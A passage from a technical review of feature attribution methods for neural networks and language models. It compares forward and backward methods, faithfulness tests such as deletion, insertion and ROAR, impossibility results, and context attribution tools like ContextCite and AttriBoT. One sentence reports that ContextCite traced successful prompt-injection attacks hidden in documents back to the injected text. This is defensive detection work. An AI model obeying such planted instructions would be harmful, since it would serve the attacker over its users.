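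Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory on small networks with two hidden layers, using simulated data, bankruptcy records of Polish companies and online shopping sessions. On all three datasets, the maps from SmoothGrad and C-LIME came to agree after only about 100 noisy copies, far fewer than the bounds require. SmoothGrad settled faster than C-LIME. The maps also agreed sooner with less noise, although the bound for C-LIME grows when σ becomes very small. The researchers suspect that this mismatch comes from their worst-case analysis. On the bankruptcy data, convergence was slower for a network with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

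These experiments confirm the shared limit but provide little evidence about the factor d, because the datasets had between 2 and 15 features. The theorem doesn't cover methods that remove parts of the input, such as RISE, KernelSHAP and ordinary LIME.

### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Ordinary LIME is related to a different backward method. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, worked out the map that LIME approaches as the number of altered images grows. For a linear function, the score of a patch is

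score = Σ_u w_u · (x_u − fill_u)

where u runs over the pixels in the patch and w_u is a pixel's weight. How strongly LIME favours copies close to the original makes no difference here. The fill value does matter. By default, LIME replaces a patch with its average colour, so a patch of uniform colour scores zero however large its weights are. For the version of LIME that handles tables, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, likewise found scores proportional to the gradient on linear functions, but warned that poor settings can make it miss important features.

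A deep network is not linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui replaced each weight with the pixel's average gradient along the straight line between the filled-in image and the original. The formula then becomes the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores in each patch. They compared this sum with LIME on 1,000 images per network. For each image, they measured the overlap between the two methods' top five patches as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either.

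| Network | Images | Overlap of top five patches |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 |
| MobileNetV2 | Photographs | 0.43 |
| DenseNet121 | Photographs | 0.42 |
| InceptionV3 | Photographs | 0.35 |

An overlap of 0.43 corresponds to two lists of five sharing three patches, while random choices would overlap by about 0.05. The agreement is well above chance but far from complete, and the scores themselves differed more than the lists. Some of the difference may be due to LIME's sampling error. LIME ran each network 1,000 times, while Integrated Gradients used 20 steps, which take about as much computation as 60 forward passes.

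The link depends on the network's output changing smoothly. A random forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and Integrated Gradients gives every pixel a score of zero. LIME can still explain it. Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel in a certain shape is bright enough. The gradient is again zero, and the forward methods disagree even with one another. Suppose the shape is spread over three patches. LIME gives each patch 1/4 if all copies have equal influence. Leave-one-out gives each patch 1, because losing any of them turns the detector off, and the Shapley value of each is 1/3.

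### Eight methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain these patterns of agreement by treating eight methods as variations on one procedure. Each method looks for a linear function g that imitates the network f on altered copies of the input:

g* = argmin_g E[loss(f, g)]

where E is the average over the altered copies. The methods differ in how they alter the input and in what g has to match. Forward methods compare outputs, using the squared error, and backward methods compare gradients. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so the best match for a set of gradients is their average. This is why averages of gradients appear in several backward methods.

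| Method | How it alters the input | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds normal noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normal noise | Gradients |
| Gradient | Adds noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Scales the input by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient times input | Scales the input by a factor just below 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Applies masks, favouring those near the original | Outputs |
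| KernelSHAP | Applies masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Leave-one-out | Applies masks that single out one part | Outputs |

In this view, maps disagree because the methods approximate the network on different sets of inputs or match different properties of it. The function 3·x1 + x2 equals the example network's output at (3, 1) and wherever else both neurons are on. At (0, 1) it gives 1, but the network outputs 2. Han and colleagues proved a general version of this, which they call a no free lunch theorem. If no linear function fits the network everywhere, an explanation that is accurate on one set of inputs is inaccurate on some other set.

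One study compared seven of the methods on networks trained on life expectancy and home loan data. The scores fell into two groups, with the gradient and SmoothGrad in one and LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input in the other. The second group includes both forward and backward methods, and all five scale their scores by the input, at least in a linear network.

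Han and colleagues recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad or C-LIME for continuous data because these recover the weights of a linear model. That is a good reason if you want to know how the output would respond to small changes. But the investor who wants to know where the $115,000 came from needs the weights multiplied by the amounts.

The framework leaves out DeepLIFT, guided backpropagation, the deconvnet and Grad-CAM. *GRALIS* (2026) uses a broader framework, based on weighted integrals, that covers Grad-CAM as well as SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. Methods that share a formula can still produce different maps in practice. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between maps of the same prediction.

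### Where both approaches fail

A forward and a backward method can give the same wrong answer. In the saturated network of Shrikumar and colleagues, which computes y = min(1, x1 + x2), leave-one-out and gradient times input both give each input a score of zero at (1, 1), as if neither contributed, because either input alone is enough to keep y at 1. A film review containing both "terrible" and "awful" could produce the same result if either word is enough for a confident negative label.

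With a reference of (0, 0), DeepLIFT and Shapley values both give each input 1/2. In the Shapley calculation, whichever input comes first raises y by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each input averages 1/2 over the two orders.

In this example, SmoothGrad and C-LIME both fail when σ = 0.1. Almost no noisy copies bring x1 + x2 below 1, so both methods give scores near zero. Both succeed when σ = 1, because about 24% of copies bring the sum below 1, and each input gets a score of about 0.24.

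The table compares the main methods on five small functions, with a fill value or reference of zero. LIME gives all masks equal influence.

| Method | 3·x1 + x2 at (3, 1) | Example network at (3, 1) | min(1, x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) at (1, 1) | min(x1, x2) at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (9, 1) | (8, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
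| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (9, 1) | (9, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (0, 1) |
| Shapley values, LIME | (9, 1) | (8.5, 1.5) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |

The function max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) is positive only when both inputs are present. Leave-one-out and gradient times input again agree, but both give each input credit for the whole output of 1. The methods that split the output correctly, both here and in the saturated case, cover the whole range between the reference and the input, and they include both forward and backward methods.

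The forward and backward methods give different answers for two of the functions, the example network and min(x1, x2). For min(x1, x2), removing x1 lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the forward methods give x1 credit. The backward methods give it none, because x2 is the smaller input all along the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the gradient for x1 is always zero. These differences come from the rules rather than the direction of the calculation, since DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule matches the Shapley values for both functions.

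## Which approach describes the network better when tested?

Neither approach does better on every test. In a recent comparison on image classifiers, the forward method RISE was better on average than the gradient methods at finding the pixels that matter to the output, but not on every network. On transformers, LRP usually does better than other backward methods, and in one experiment it also did better than leave-one-out. The tests have weaknesses, and the choice of fill value can determine which method does best.

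### The deletion and insertion tests

A map can look convincing without being accurate. People tend to trust a map that highlights what they would have looked at themselves, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes as confirmation bias. Researchers therefore check maps against the network's behaviour. The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the input parts from the highest score to the lowest.
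2. Replace the top-ranked part with the fill value and run the network.
3. Replace the next part as well, run the network again, and continue down the list.
4. Average the target score over all the steps. A lower average means a better map, because the score fell sooner.

The insertion test starts from an input made entirely of fill and restores the parts in the same order, so a higher average is better. With the same fill value, it produces the same images as a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked parts first.

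In the example network with input (3, 1) and a fill value of zero, removing x1 first gives outputs of 10, 2 and 0, which average 4. Removing x2 first gives 10, 9 and 0, which average 6.3. Leave-one-out's (8, 1), LRP's (9, 1) and the Shapley values (8.5, 1.5) all rank x1 first, so they get the same test result, which depends only on the order of the scores and not their size.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, ran the first large deletion test on colour photographs. They compared LRP with the gradient and the deconvnet, using 5,040 images from each of three collections: SUN397, MIT Places and ImageNet. They divided each image into regions of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the regions with random values, one after another, until they had replaced 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. Their score, the area over the perturbation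 curve, is the average over all images of

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · Σ_k (f(x) − f(x after k removals))

where k runs from 0 to L, the number of removals. Higher is better. In the example network, removing x1 first gives (0 + 8 + 10)/3 = 6, while removing x2 first gives about 3.7.

LRP scored highest on all three collections, followed by the deconvnet. On SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. Samek and colleagues suggest that its slopes were unreliable there because the classifier had been trained on a different collection, MIT Places. The gradient was also at a disadvantage because it measures the effect of slight changes, while the test replaced whole regions.

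All five researchers had helped to develop LRP. They argue that the test doesn't favour their method, because nothing in the test depends on conservation. That seems right, but all three methods tested were backward, so the result doesn't show how LRP compares with forward methods. The test also involved chance, so Samek and colleagues repeated the random fills ten times to reduce its effect. Testing two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

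### Retraining after removal

The deletion test assumes that the score falls because the network has lost information, not because the altered image looks strange. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, in 2019 to avoid this assumption. As *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes it, the researcher computes a map for every training and test image, removes a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. Because the new network is trained on images that contain the fill value, the gaps are no longer unfamiliar. A large drop in accuracy means that the map found pixels with information that the remaining pixels could not replace.

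This takes a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) tested eight methods at five levels of removal with three repeats, which meant training 120 networks, and had to leave out ImageNet for this reason.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) tested methods on the small pictures of CIFAR-10 by removing the pixels each one chose. With Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a relative of DeepLIFT), accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels were gone. Grad-CAM and the mask search of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi did best. Part of their advantage probably came from smoothness, because smoothing another method's map made it do about as well. A grainy map picks out scattered pixels, and removing them can leave enough of each object for a new network to recognise.

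A more basic problem is that the test measures new networks instead of the one that produced the maps. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR indicates which features matter in the dataset. If a classifier recognises horses only by a photographer's watermark, a correct map highlights the watermark. But a new network trained without watermarks can learn to recognise the horses themselves. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score.

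The shape of the removed area can also reveal the answer, since a hole shaped like a horse suggests that the image showed a horse. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a test called ROAD that hides the outline by filling the gap with a noisy blend of nearby pixels. ROAD needs no retraining, but as *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out, it works only for images.

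### Forward and backward methods on the same networks

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, compared nine methods on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, using 1,000 ImageNet images. They subtracted the deletion average from the insertion average, so a higher score is better. They replaced missing pixels with a blurred copy of the image for insertion and with zeros for deletion. The table shows seven of the methods.

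| Method | Type | Insertion minus deletion | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | Trained mask network | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| RISE | Forward | 0.422 | 12.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Backward | 0.390 | 0.013 |
| Mask search with a fixed area | Hybrid | 0.386 | 4.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | Backward | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| GradientSHAP | Backward, with random references | 0.343 | 0.014 |
| Gradient | Backward | 0.294 | 0.008 |

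RISE scored somewhat higher than Integrated Gradients but took about 140 times as long. Its lead depended on the network. It came first on VGG16 but did poorly on the vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. Møller and colleagues suspect that RISE's smooth, rounded maps are less suited to networks that divide the image into patches.

Ra-NEM, the paper's own method, is trained to do well on this test. It uses a second network, trained on 10,000 images, to rank the pixels. Each training step keeps a random number of top-ranked pixels, fills in the rest and runs the classifier on the result. Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the four networks and fifth on VGG16. On ResNet-50, removing pixels in the order it ranked them changed the predicted class after 17% of the image was removed on average, compared with 24% for RISE and 31% for Integrated Gradients. This second measure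 also removes pixels, so it is not independent evidence that the maps are more accurate. But the results show that the usual methods are far from the best possible score.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks, also with 1,000 images. They checked whether a map's highest point fell inside a box around the object. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean that the methods ranked in the same order on every network. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, one of the newer transformers, it was 0.17. A method that does well on one network may therefore do badly on another.

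On the transformer ViT-B/16, the map's highest point fell inside the box around the object for 93% of images with Grad-CAM, 87% with LIME, 83% with AttnLRP, 76% with a sliding square, 73% with RISE and 64% with Integrated Gradients. Because the boxes were large, a random point fell inside 61% of the time. On three other networks, Grad-CAM reached 100%, but only 51% to 60% of its total score lay on the object itself. This test measures whether a map highlights the object, but a network may rely on the background.

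Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which changes random groups of pixels and compares the pixels' scores with the resulting change in output. The methods performed almost the same on this test. It used only 20 random groups per image instead of the usual 100, so sampling error may have hidden some differences.

Results from other fields are also mixed. For networks that take DNA sequences as input, *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) reports that two forward methods, saturation mutagenesis and LIME, restored the prediction fastest in the insertion test. But when the task was to predict the binding of the proteins SP1 or TBP, no method reliably found the positions that mattered. On satellite images, *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) found that a sliding square did best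 on one faithfulness measure (0.73), Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT on another (0.61), and a random map on a third measure. The sliding square's result is not surprising, because the first measure compares a method's scores with the change in output when parts of the image are covered, and a sliding square records those changes.

Among backward methods for transformers, the evidence mostly favours LRP. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) tested it on three models of gene activity in cells. AttnLRP scored 1.28, 0.95 and 5.14 on a removal test, while gradient times input scored −0.60, −0.12 and 0.27, and a random order scored about zero. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) counted how many top-ranked tokens had to change to correct the output in 60 language model failures. The average was 1.7 with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP and 3.7 with the gradient.

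There are exceptions. When Ayyar and colleagues tested seven methods on photographs of Mexican buildings, AttnLRP came third in the deletion test but last in the insertion test, scoring 0.55 while every other method scored at least 0.82. A method can be good at finding the parts of an input that the network needs but poor at finding a set of parts that is enough for the prediction.

### Why LRP can beat leave-one-out at deletion

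You et al. compared LRP with leave-one-out. In their example 2·3·4 = 24, AttnLRP gives (6, 6, 12) or (12, 6, 6), depending on how the network groups the multiplications. Leave-one-out gives (24, 24, 24) either way, because setting any factor to zero makes the product zero. These scores add up to 72, so a method that conserves relevance can't match them, because its scores must add up to the output, 24.

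Implementation invariance doesn't guarantee agreement with leave-one-out. In tests on small attention networks that recognise handwritten digits, Integrated Gradients gave identical maps for the two groupings, but their correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. AttnLRP's two maps had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, and of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

The main experiment used the language model BERT on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB). To remove a token, You and colleagues masked it so that the other tokens could not attend to it. They ran the deletion test twice, once removing the least relevant tokens first and once removing the most relevant first. The combined deletion measure in the table is the first result minus the second, so higher is better.

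| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: combined deletion measure | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: combined deletion measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0.78 | 1 | 3.14 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |

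On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did. You et al. attribute this to the softmax rule, which CP-LRP avoids by treating the attention weights as constants. Treating the weights as constants only in layers 7 to 12 was enough to raise the correlation with leave-one-out to 0.55. Doing so in every layer except the first gave a combined deletion measure of 0.98, well above the scores of both standard versions of LRP.

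Leave-one-out directly measures the effect of removing a token, but it removes only one at a time, while the deletion test removes many together. This can explain why LRP beat it at deletion. Suppose a review contains the words "terrible", "awful" and "slow". An attention block gives "terrible" and "awful" a weight of ½ each, and both have a value of 10, so the block's output is 10. "Slow" gets no weight in the block but adds 2 by another route, for a total of 12.

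If we remove "terrible", all the weight moves to "awful" and the output stays at 12. The same happens if we remove "awful" instead, so leave-one-out gives the three words (0, 0, 2). CP-LRP divides the 10 according to the weights and gives (5, 5, 2). The deletion test then goes as follows:

- In leave-one-out's order, "slow" goes first. The output falls from 12 to 10, stays at 10 after the second removal and then falls to 0.
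- In CP-LRP's order, "terrible" and "awful" go first. The output stays at 12, falls to 2 and then to 0.

After the three removals, the outputs average 6.7 with leave-one-out's order and 4.7 with CP-LRP's. CP-LRP does better on this test, although leave-one-out correctly predicted the effect of removing each input on its own.

This probably explains part of the large gap on IMDB, because long reviews often express the same opinion several times. Another likely reason is that the IMDB deletion test removed blocks of 16 tokens to save time, while the leave-one-out scores were computed one token at a time. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects. On SST, where the test removed single tokens, the gap was small. Leave-one-out was the best method there at identifying tokens the network could do without, while LRP was better at identifying the most important ones.

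These results don't show that backward methods are better than forward methods in general. The Shapley values in the three-word example are also (5, 5, 2), because their calculation includes the case where both "terrible" and "awful" are missing. But for a long review, a forward method would have to sample combinations of missing words to find such joint effects. You et al. did not include KernelSHAP or RISE, and they tested only BERT and small attention networks.

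### The fill value can decide the winner

A deletion test is itself a forward method, so it has the same problem of giving the network unfamiliar inputs, and it may favour methods that change the input in a similar way.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues proved in *Back to the Baseline* (2025) that this can happen even in a linear network. If the test replaces inputs with zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and a sliding square all give the best possible ranking. If it adds random noise to the inputs instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best possible ranking. For the investor with two holdings, a test with zeros ranks A first because A contributed more, while a test with small changes ranks B first because each extra dollar in B returns more. The methods that do best with zeros include both forward and backward methods, and their scores all depend on the size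 of the input.

In real networks, the effect is harder to predict. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 images and found that the deletion test's ranking of the methods changed considerably with the fill value. The insertion test's ranking was more stable, but this was because the test starts from an image made entirely of fill, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data. A map can therefore score well by quickly making the image resemble the training data. In the deletion test, about 80% of the score came from images that still resembled the training data.

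The choice of fill mattered less when Møller and colleagues compared three methods on ConvNeXt. RISE's score changed from 0.267 with zeros to 0.198 with blur, but the order was Ra-NEM, RISE and Integrated Gradients with every fill they tried. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, Grad-CAM and a gradient-weighted form of attention rollout were always the top two in the deletion test, but which came first depended on the fill. A change of fill seems less likely to reverse large differences between methods than small ones.

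Realistic fills can still give a correct map a bad score. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, but when the snow is removed, a generative network fills the gap with more snow, so the prediction doesn't change. Picard and colleagues propose a fill image designed to produce zero activity in the tested network's second-to-last layer. This image removed information with less distortion than the standard fills they tested, but each network needs its own.

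Some tests on language models have a related flaw. They weaken each token according to its score instead of removing whole tokens, so a map that gives high scores to many tokens leaves more of the text intact. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such a map can do better on the test simply because the model receives more information. It proposes adjusting the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

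### Methods often disagree, and agreement proves little

In interviews for Krishna and colleagues' *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. This fits the low rank correlations the paper reports between methods.

One proposed remedy is to train networks so that different methods agree about them. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks that lets developers control how much the methods disagree. This spares users from conflicting maps, but agreement doesn't show that the maps are right. In the saturated network, for example, leave-one-out and gradient times input agree but are both wrong.

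*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to internal features extracted from a language model, then changed those features directly to measure their effects. The methods' agreement with one another was a poor predictor of their agreement with the measured effects.

### What a map can't establish

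People often use a map to predict what would happen if an input changed. A loan applicant with a positive score for income, for example, may conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can't guarantee a better answer to such questions than random guessing. The theorem covers every method with two properties:

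- Completeness: the scores add up to the output minus the average output for the reference inputs.
- Linearity: if the network is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties, so the theorem applies to backward and forward methods alike.

Suppose a network with one input outputs 10 when the input is 2, and 0 when the input is the reference value of 0. Completeness then requires a score of 10. The network could be f(x) = 5x, or it could rise to 12 at x = 1 and then fall in a straight line through 10 at x = 2. Both networks get the same score, but increasing the input slightly from 2 raises the output of the first and lowers that of the second. The gradients at x = 2 are 5 for the first and −2 for the second, so they distinguish the two networks.

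Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two kinds of behaviour near the input, provided that the network can represent functions made of straight pieces, as ReLU networks can, and that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood in question. They express the result as a limit on any rule that uses only the map to choose between two hypotheses:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

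Specificity is the guaranteed minimum probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the guaranteed minimum probability of rejecting it when the second hypothesis is true. Deciding by coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

This is a worst-case result, so the maps could still be informative for networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of several datasets and used each method to predict whether increasing an individual feature would raise the output, and whether the output depended much on that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image test was on single pixels, which is harder than testing whole regions.

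*Local Additive Feature Attribution* overstates the theorem by describing it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both satisfy completeness and linearity, and the theorem concerns what users can conclude from their scores. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, which users can rely on for questions about sufficiently small changes.

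*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, for simple functions whose inputs act as a group. In the product 2·3·4, setting one or more factors to zero lowers the output by 24. Three separate scores can't express this, but one score for the whole group can, so the paper proposes scoring groups of inputs.

To answer a specific question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network repeatedly instead of interpreting a map. To find out whether a higher income would help the loan applicant, they would make 20 copies of the application with evenly spaced incomes, from somewhat below the actual income to somewhat above it, and compare the network's average output for the lower half with its average for the upper half. This takes 20 forward passes for one feature and involves no random draws.

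## How can forward methods be made cheap enough for long prompts?

Forward methods become practical for long prompts when they remove whole sentences or documents instead of single tokens and assume that only a few of them matter. ContextCite, for example, used 32 runs of the model to explain an answer based on 98 sentences. Other methods reuse computation between runs, substitute a smaller model, or move the runs into a training phase done once for all later prompts. Each of these shortcuts depends on an assumption about the model, and the scores can be badly wrong when that assumption is false.

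The target score is usually the log-probability of the answer that the model gave. If the answer consists of the tokens r_1 to r_T, this is

log p(answer | prompt) = Σ_t log p(r_t | prompt, r_1, …, r_{t−1})

One forward pass over the prompt and the answer together gives every term, so the method doesn't need to generate a new answer each time it removes a passage. AttnLRP avoids the repeated runs by using a single backward pass, but it requires access to the model's internals and enough memory.

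### Removing sentences instead of tokens

Leave-one-out on a 4,096-token prompt takes 4,097 runs if it removes one token at a time, but about 165 if it removes one sentence at a time and sentences average 25 tokens. If the prompt consists of ten documents, removing one document at a time takes 11 runs. How much this helps depends on the text. In the datasets that *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used, news articles averaged 32 sentences and Wikipedia articles 166, and the longest article had 872.

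Scoring inputs in groups hides differences within each group. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which the model Phi-3.5-mini was asked about a kicker's shortest field goal in a football report and correctly answered 21 yards. The sentence with that number also mentions a 25-yard field goal and a 2-yard touchdown run, so a high score for the sentence doesn't show which number the model used.

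Removing a sentence can also change the meaning of the next one. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John. Removing whole documents causes this problem less often but gives even less detail.

### ContextCite: a sparse model of random removals

ContextCite is close to LIME. It keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, runs the model on what remains, and repeats this with new random masks. It then fits a linear model to the log odds of the answer:

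log(p_k / (1 − p_k)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i · z_k,i

Here p_k is the probability of the original answer under mask k, z_k,i is 1 if the mask keeps sentence i and 0 otherwise, and the weights w_i are the scores. Unlike LIME, ContextCite gives every mask equal influence.

With 98 sentences there are 99 unknowns, and ordinary regression can't determine them from 32 runs. Like LIME, ContextCite uses the lasso to set most weights to zero. This works if the answer depends on only a few sentences, which was often the case when Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed sentences one by one and counted those that changed the answer's probability at least twofold. Statistical theory then says that the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to

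k · log(d)

where d is the number of sentences and k is the number that matter. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 raises log(d) by half, while leave-one-out needs ten times as many runs.

In tests with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, ContextCite used 32 runs and matched or beat attention weights, gradients and leave-one-out. Leave-one-out needs about five times as many runs for a typical Wikipedia article. The tests measured the effect of removing up to five top-ranked sentences together, and how well the scores predicted the effects of random removals. When documents contained hidden malicious instructions, ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B and in 18 of 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini.

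A linear model fits badly when several sentences repeat the same fact. If m sentences state it and any one of them is enough for the network to answer, removing one copy matters only when the mask has also removed the other m − 1, which happens with probability 1/2^(m−1). Each copy's weight is therefore half the full effect when there are two copies and a sixteenth when there are five, and the lasso may reduce weights that small to zero. Leave-one-out gives each copy zero even when there are only two. The method also works less well on single words than on sentences, because an answer depends on more words than sentences and the words interact more strongly.

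ContextCite can also miss indirect effects. If the answer says "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the model's previous sentence, which stays in place during every run, so the source for the birth year may get no credit for the age.

The 32 runs are independent, so they can all happen at once. Users can reuse them to explain every statement in the answer. Since the masks are random, a different seed gives somewhat different scores. Users can test the fit by setting aside a few masks and checking whether the linear model predicts their effects.

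### AttriBoT: shortcuts for leave-one-out

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) aims for leave-one-out scores with less computation. Its first shortcut is to reuse the computation for the beginning of the prompt. In most language models, the keys and values for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so when the method removes the 60th sentence, it can reuse the stored keys and values for the first 59. On average this saves half the computation, and the measured speed-up was about 1.6-fold. The scores stay the same apart from rounding errors.

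Another shortcut is to search in stages. The method first removes paragraphs one at a time, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then tests only the sentences in those. For a prompt with ten paragraphs of ten sentences, testing the paragraphs takes 11 runs. If two paragraphs remain, testing their 20 sentences takes 21 more runs on a prompt one fifth as long, equivalent to about four full runs. The total is about 15 full runs instead of 101. For Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, a paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores. The search can fail when two paragraphs contain the same fact, because removing either one alone has little effect and the method may discard both.

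The largest reduction in computation comes from using a smaller model of the same family to score the large model's answer with and without each sentence. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter model, which needs about one seventieth of the large model's computation per run, still reached 0.88. Smaller models can also shortlist sentences to check with the large one. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores in the large model.

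Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Liu and colleagues found that AttriBoT could match ContextCite's accuracy with far less computation, but they measured accuracy as agreement with exact leave-one-out. This measure favours AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, while ContextCite estimates a different quantity by averaging over prompts with about half the sentences missing.

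A small model may also need to read facts that the large model already knows. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) show in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* that such prior knowledge affects the scores. A passage can support the answer and still score near zero, because the model would have given the same answer without it. They compared each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning taught the model the information in the passages. For LLaMA 3 8B, the two rankings overlapped by only 0.36 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, for four methods including ContextCite and AttriBoT. Sampling error may account for some of the disagreement.

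Although Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a fault, the rankings can be correct for input attention, because a passage that no longer affects the output no longer contributes to it. But the result suggests that a small stand-in model may give a high score to a passage the large model didn't need.

### Choosing the next removal from earlier results

ContextCite chooses all its masks in advance. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each mask using the results so far. Their method, CAMAB, treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between slot machines of unknown value. It works as follows:

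1. Start with a probability distribution over the weight of each sentence.
2. Draw one set of weights from this distribution. If three sentences get 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3, keep the first and third.
3. Run the model on the kept sentences and record the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.
4. Update the distribution and return to step 2 until the query budget runs out. The average weights are the scores.

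Sentences that seem useful stay in most prompts, while uncertain ones are included in some and left out of others, so the queries focus on the uncertain ones. The table shows how similar Llama-3.1-8B's answer was to the original after the three top-ranked sentences were removed. Lower similarity is better.

| Method | HotpotQA, 20 queries | 40 | 60 | News summaries, 20 queries | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
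| CAMAB | 0.464 | 0.421 | 0.418 | 0.526 | 0.485 | 0.480 |
| SHAP | 0.598 | 0.471 | 0.444 | 0.532 | 0.483 | 0.478 |
| ContextCite | 0.549 | 0.537 | 0.529 | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.532 |

On HotpotQA, CAMAB did better with 40 queries than SHAP did with 60. Pan and colleagues report savings of up to 30% overall. On news summaries, CAMAB and SHAP performed almost the same. Pan and colleagues suggest that this is because news articles put their main points in predictable places.

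The poor result for ContextCite is harder to interpret, because the method used a different target score from the other two. The *ContextCite* paper also reports the opposite order, with its own regression doing better than KernelSHAP's.

CAMAB's queries can't run at the same time, because each depends on the previous one. Once CAMAB has strong evidence that a sentence helps, it rarely tests the prompt without that sentence. This is enough to rank sentences but makes the size of the effect less certain. Pan and colleagues warn that the search can settle on a poor solution and that SHAP or ContextCite may be better when many queries can be run. CAMAB needs only the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, which some commercial interfaces provide.

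### Sketching: estimating all removals from random directions

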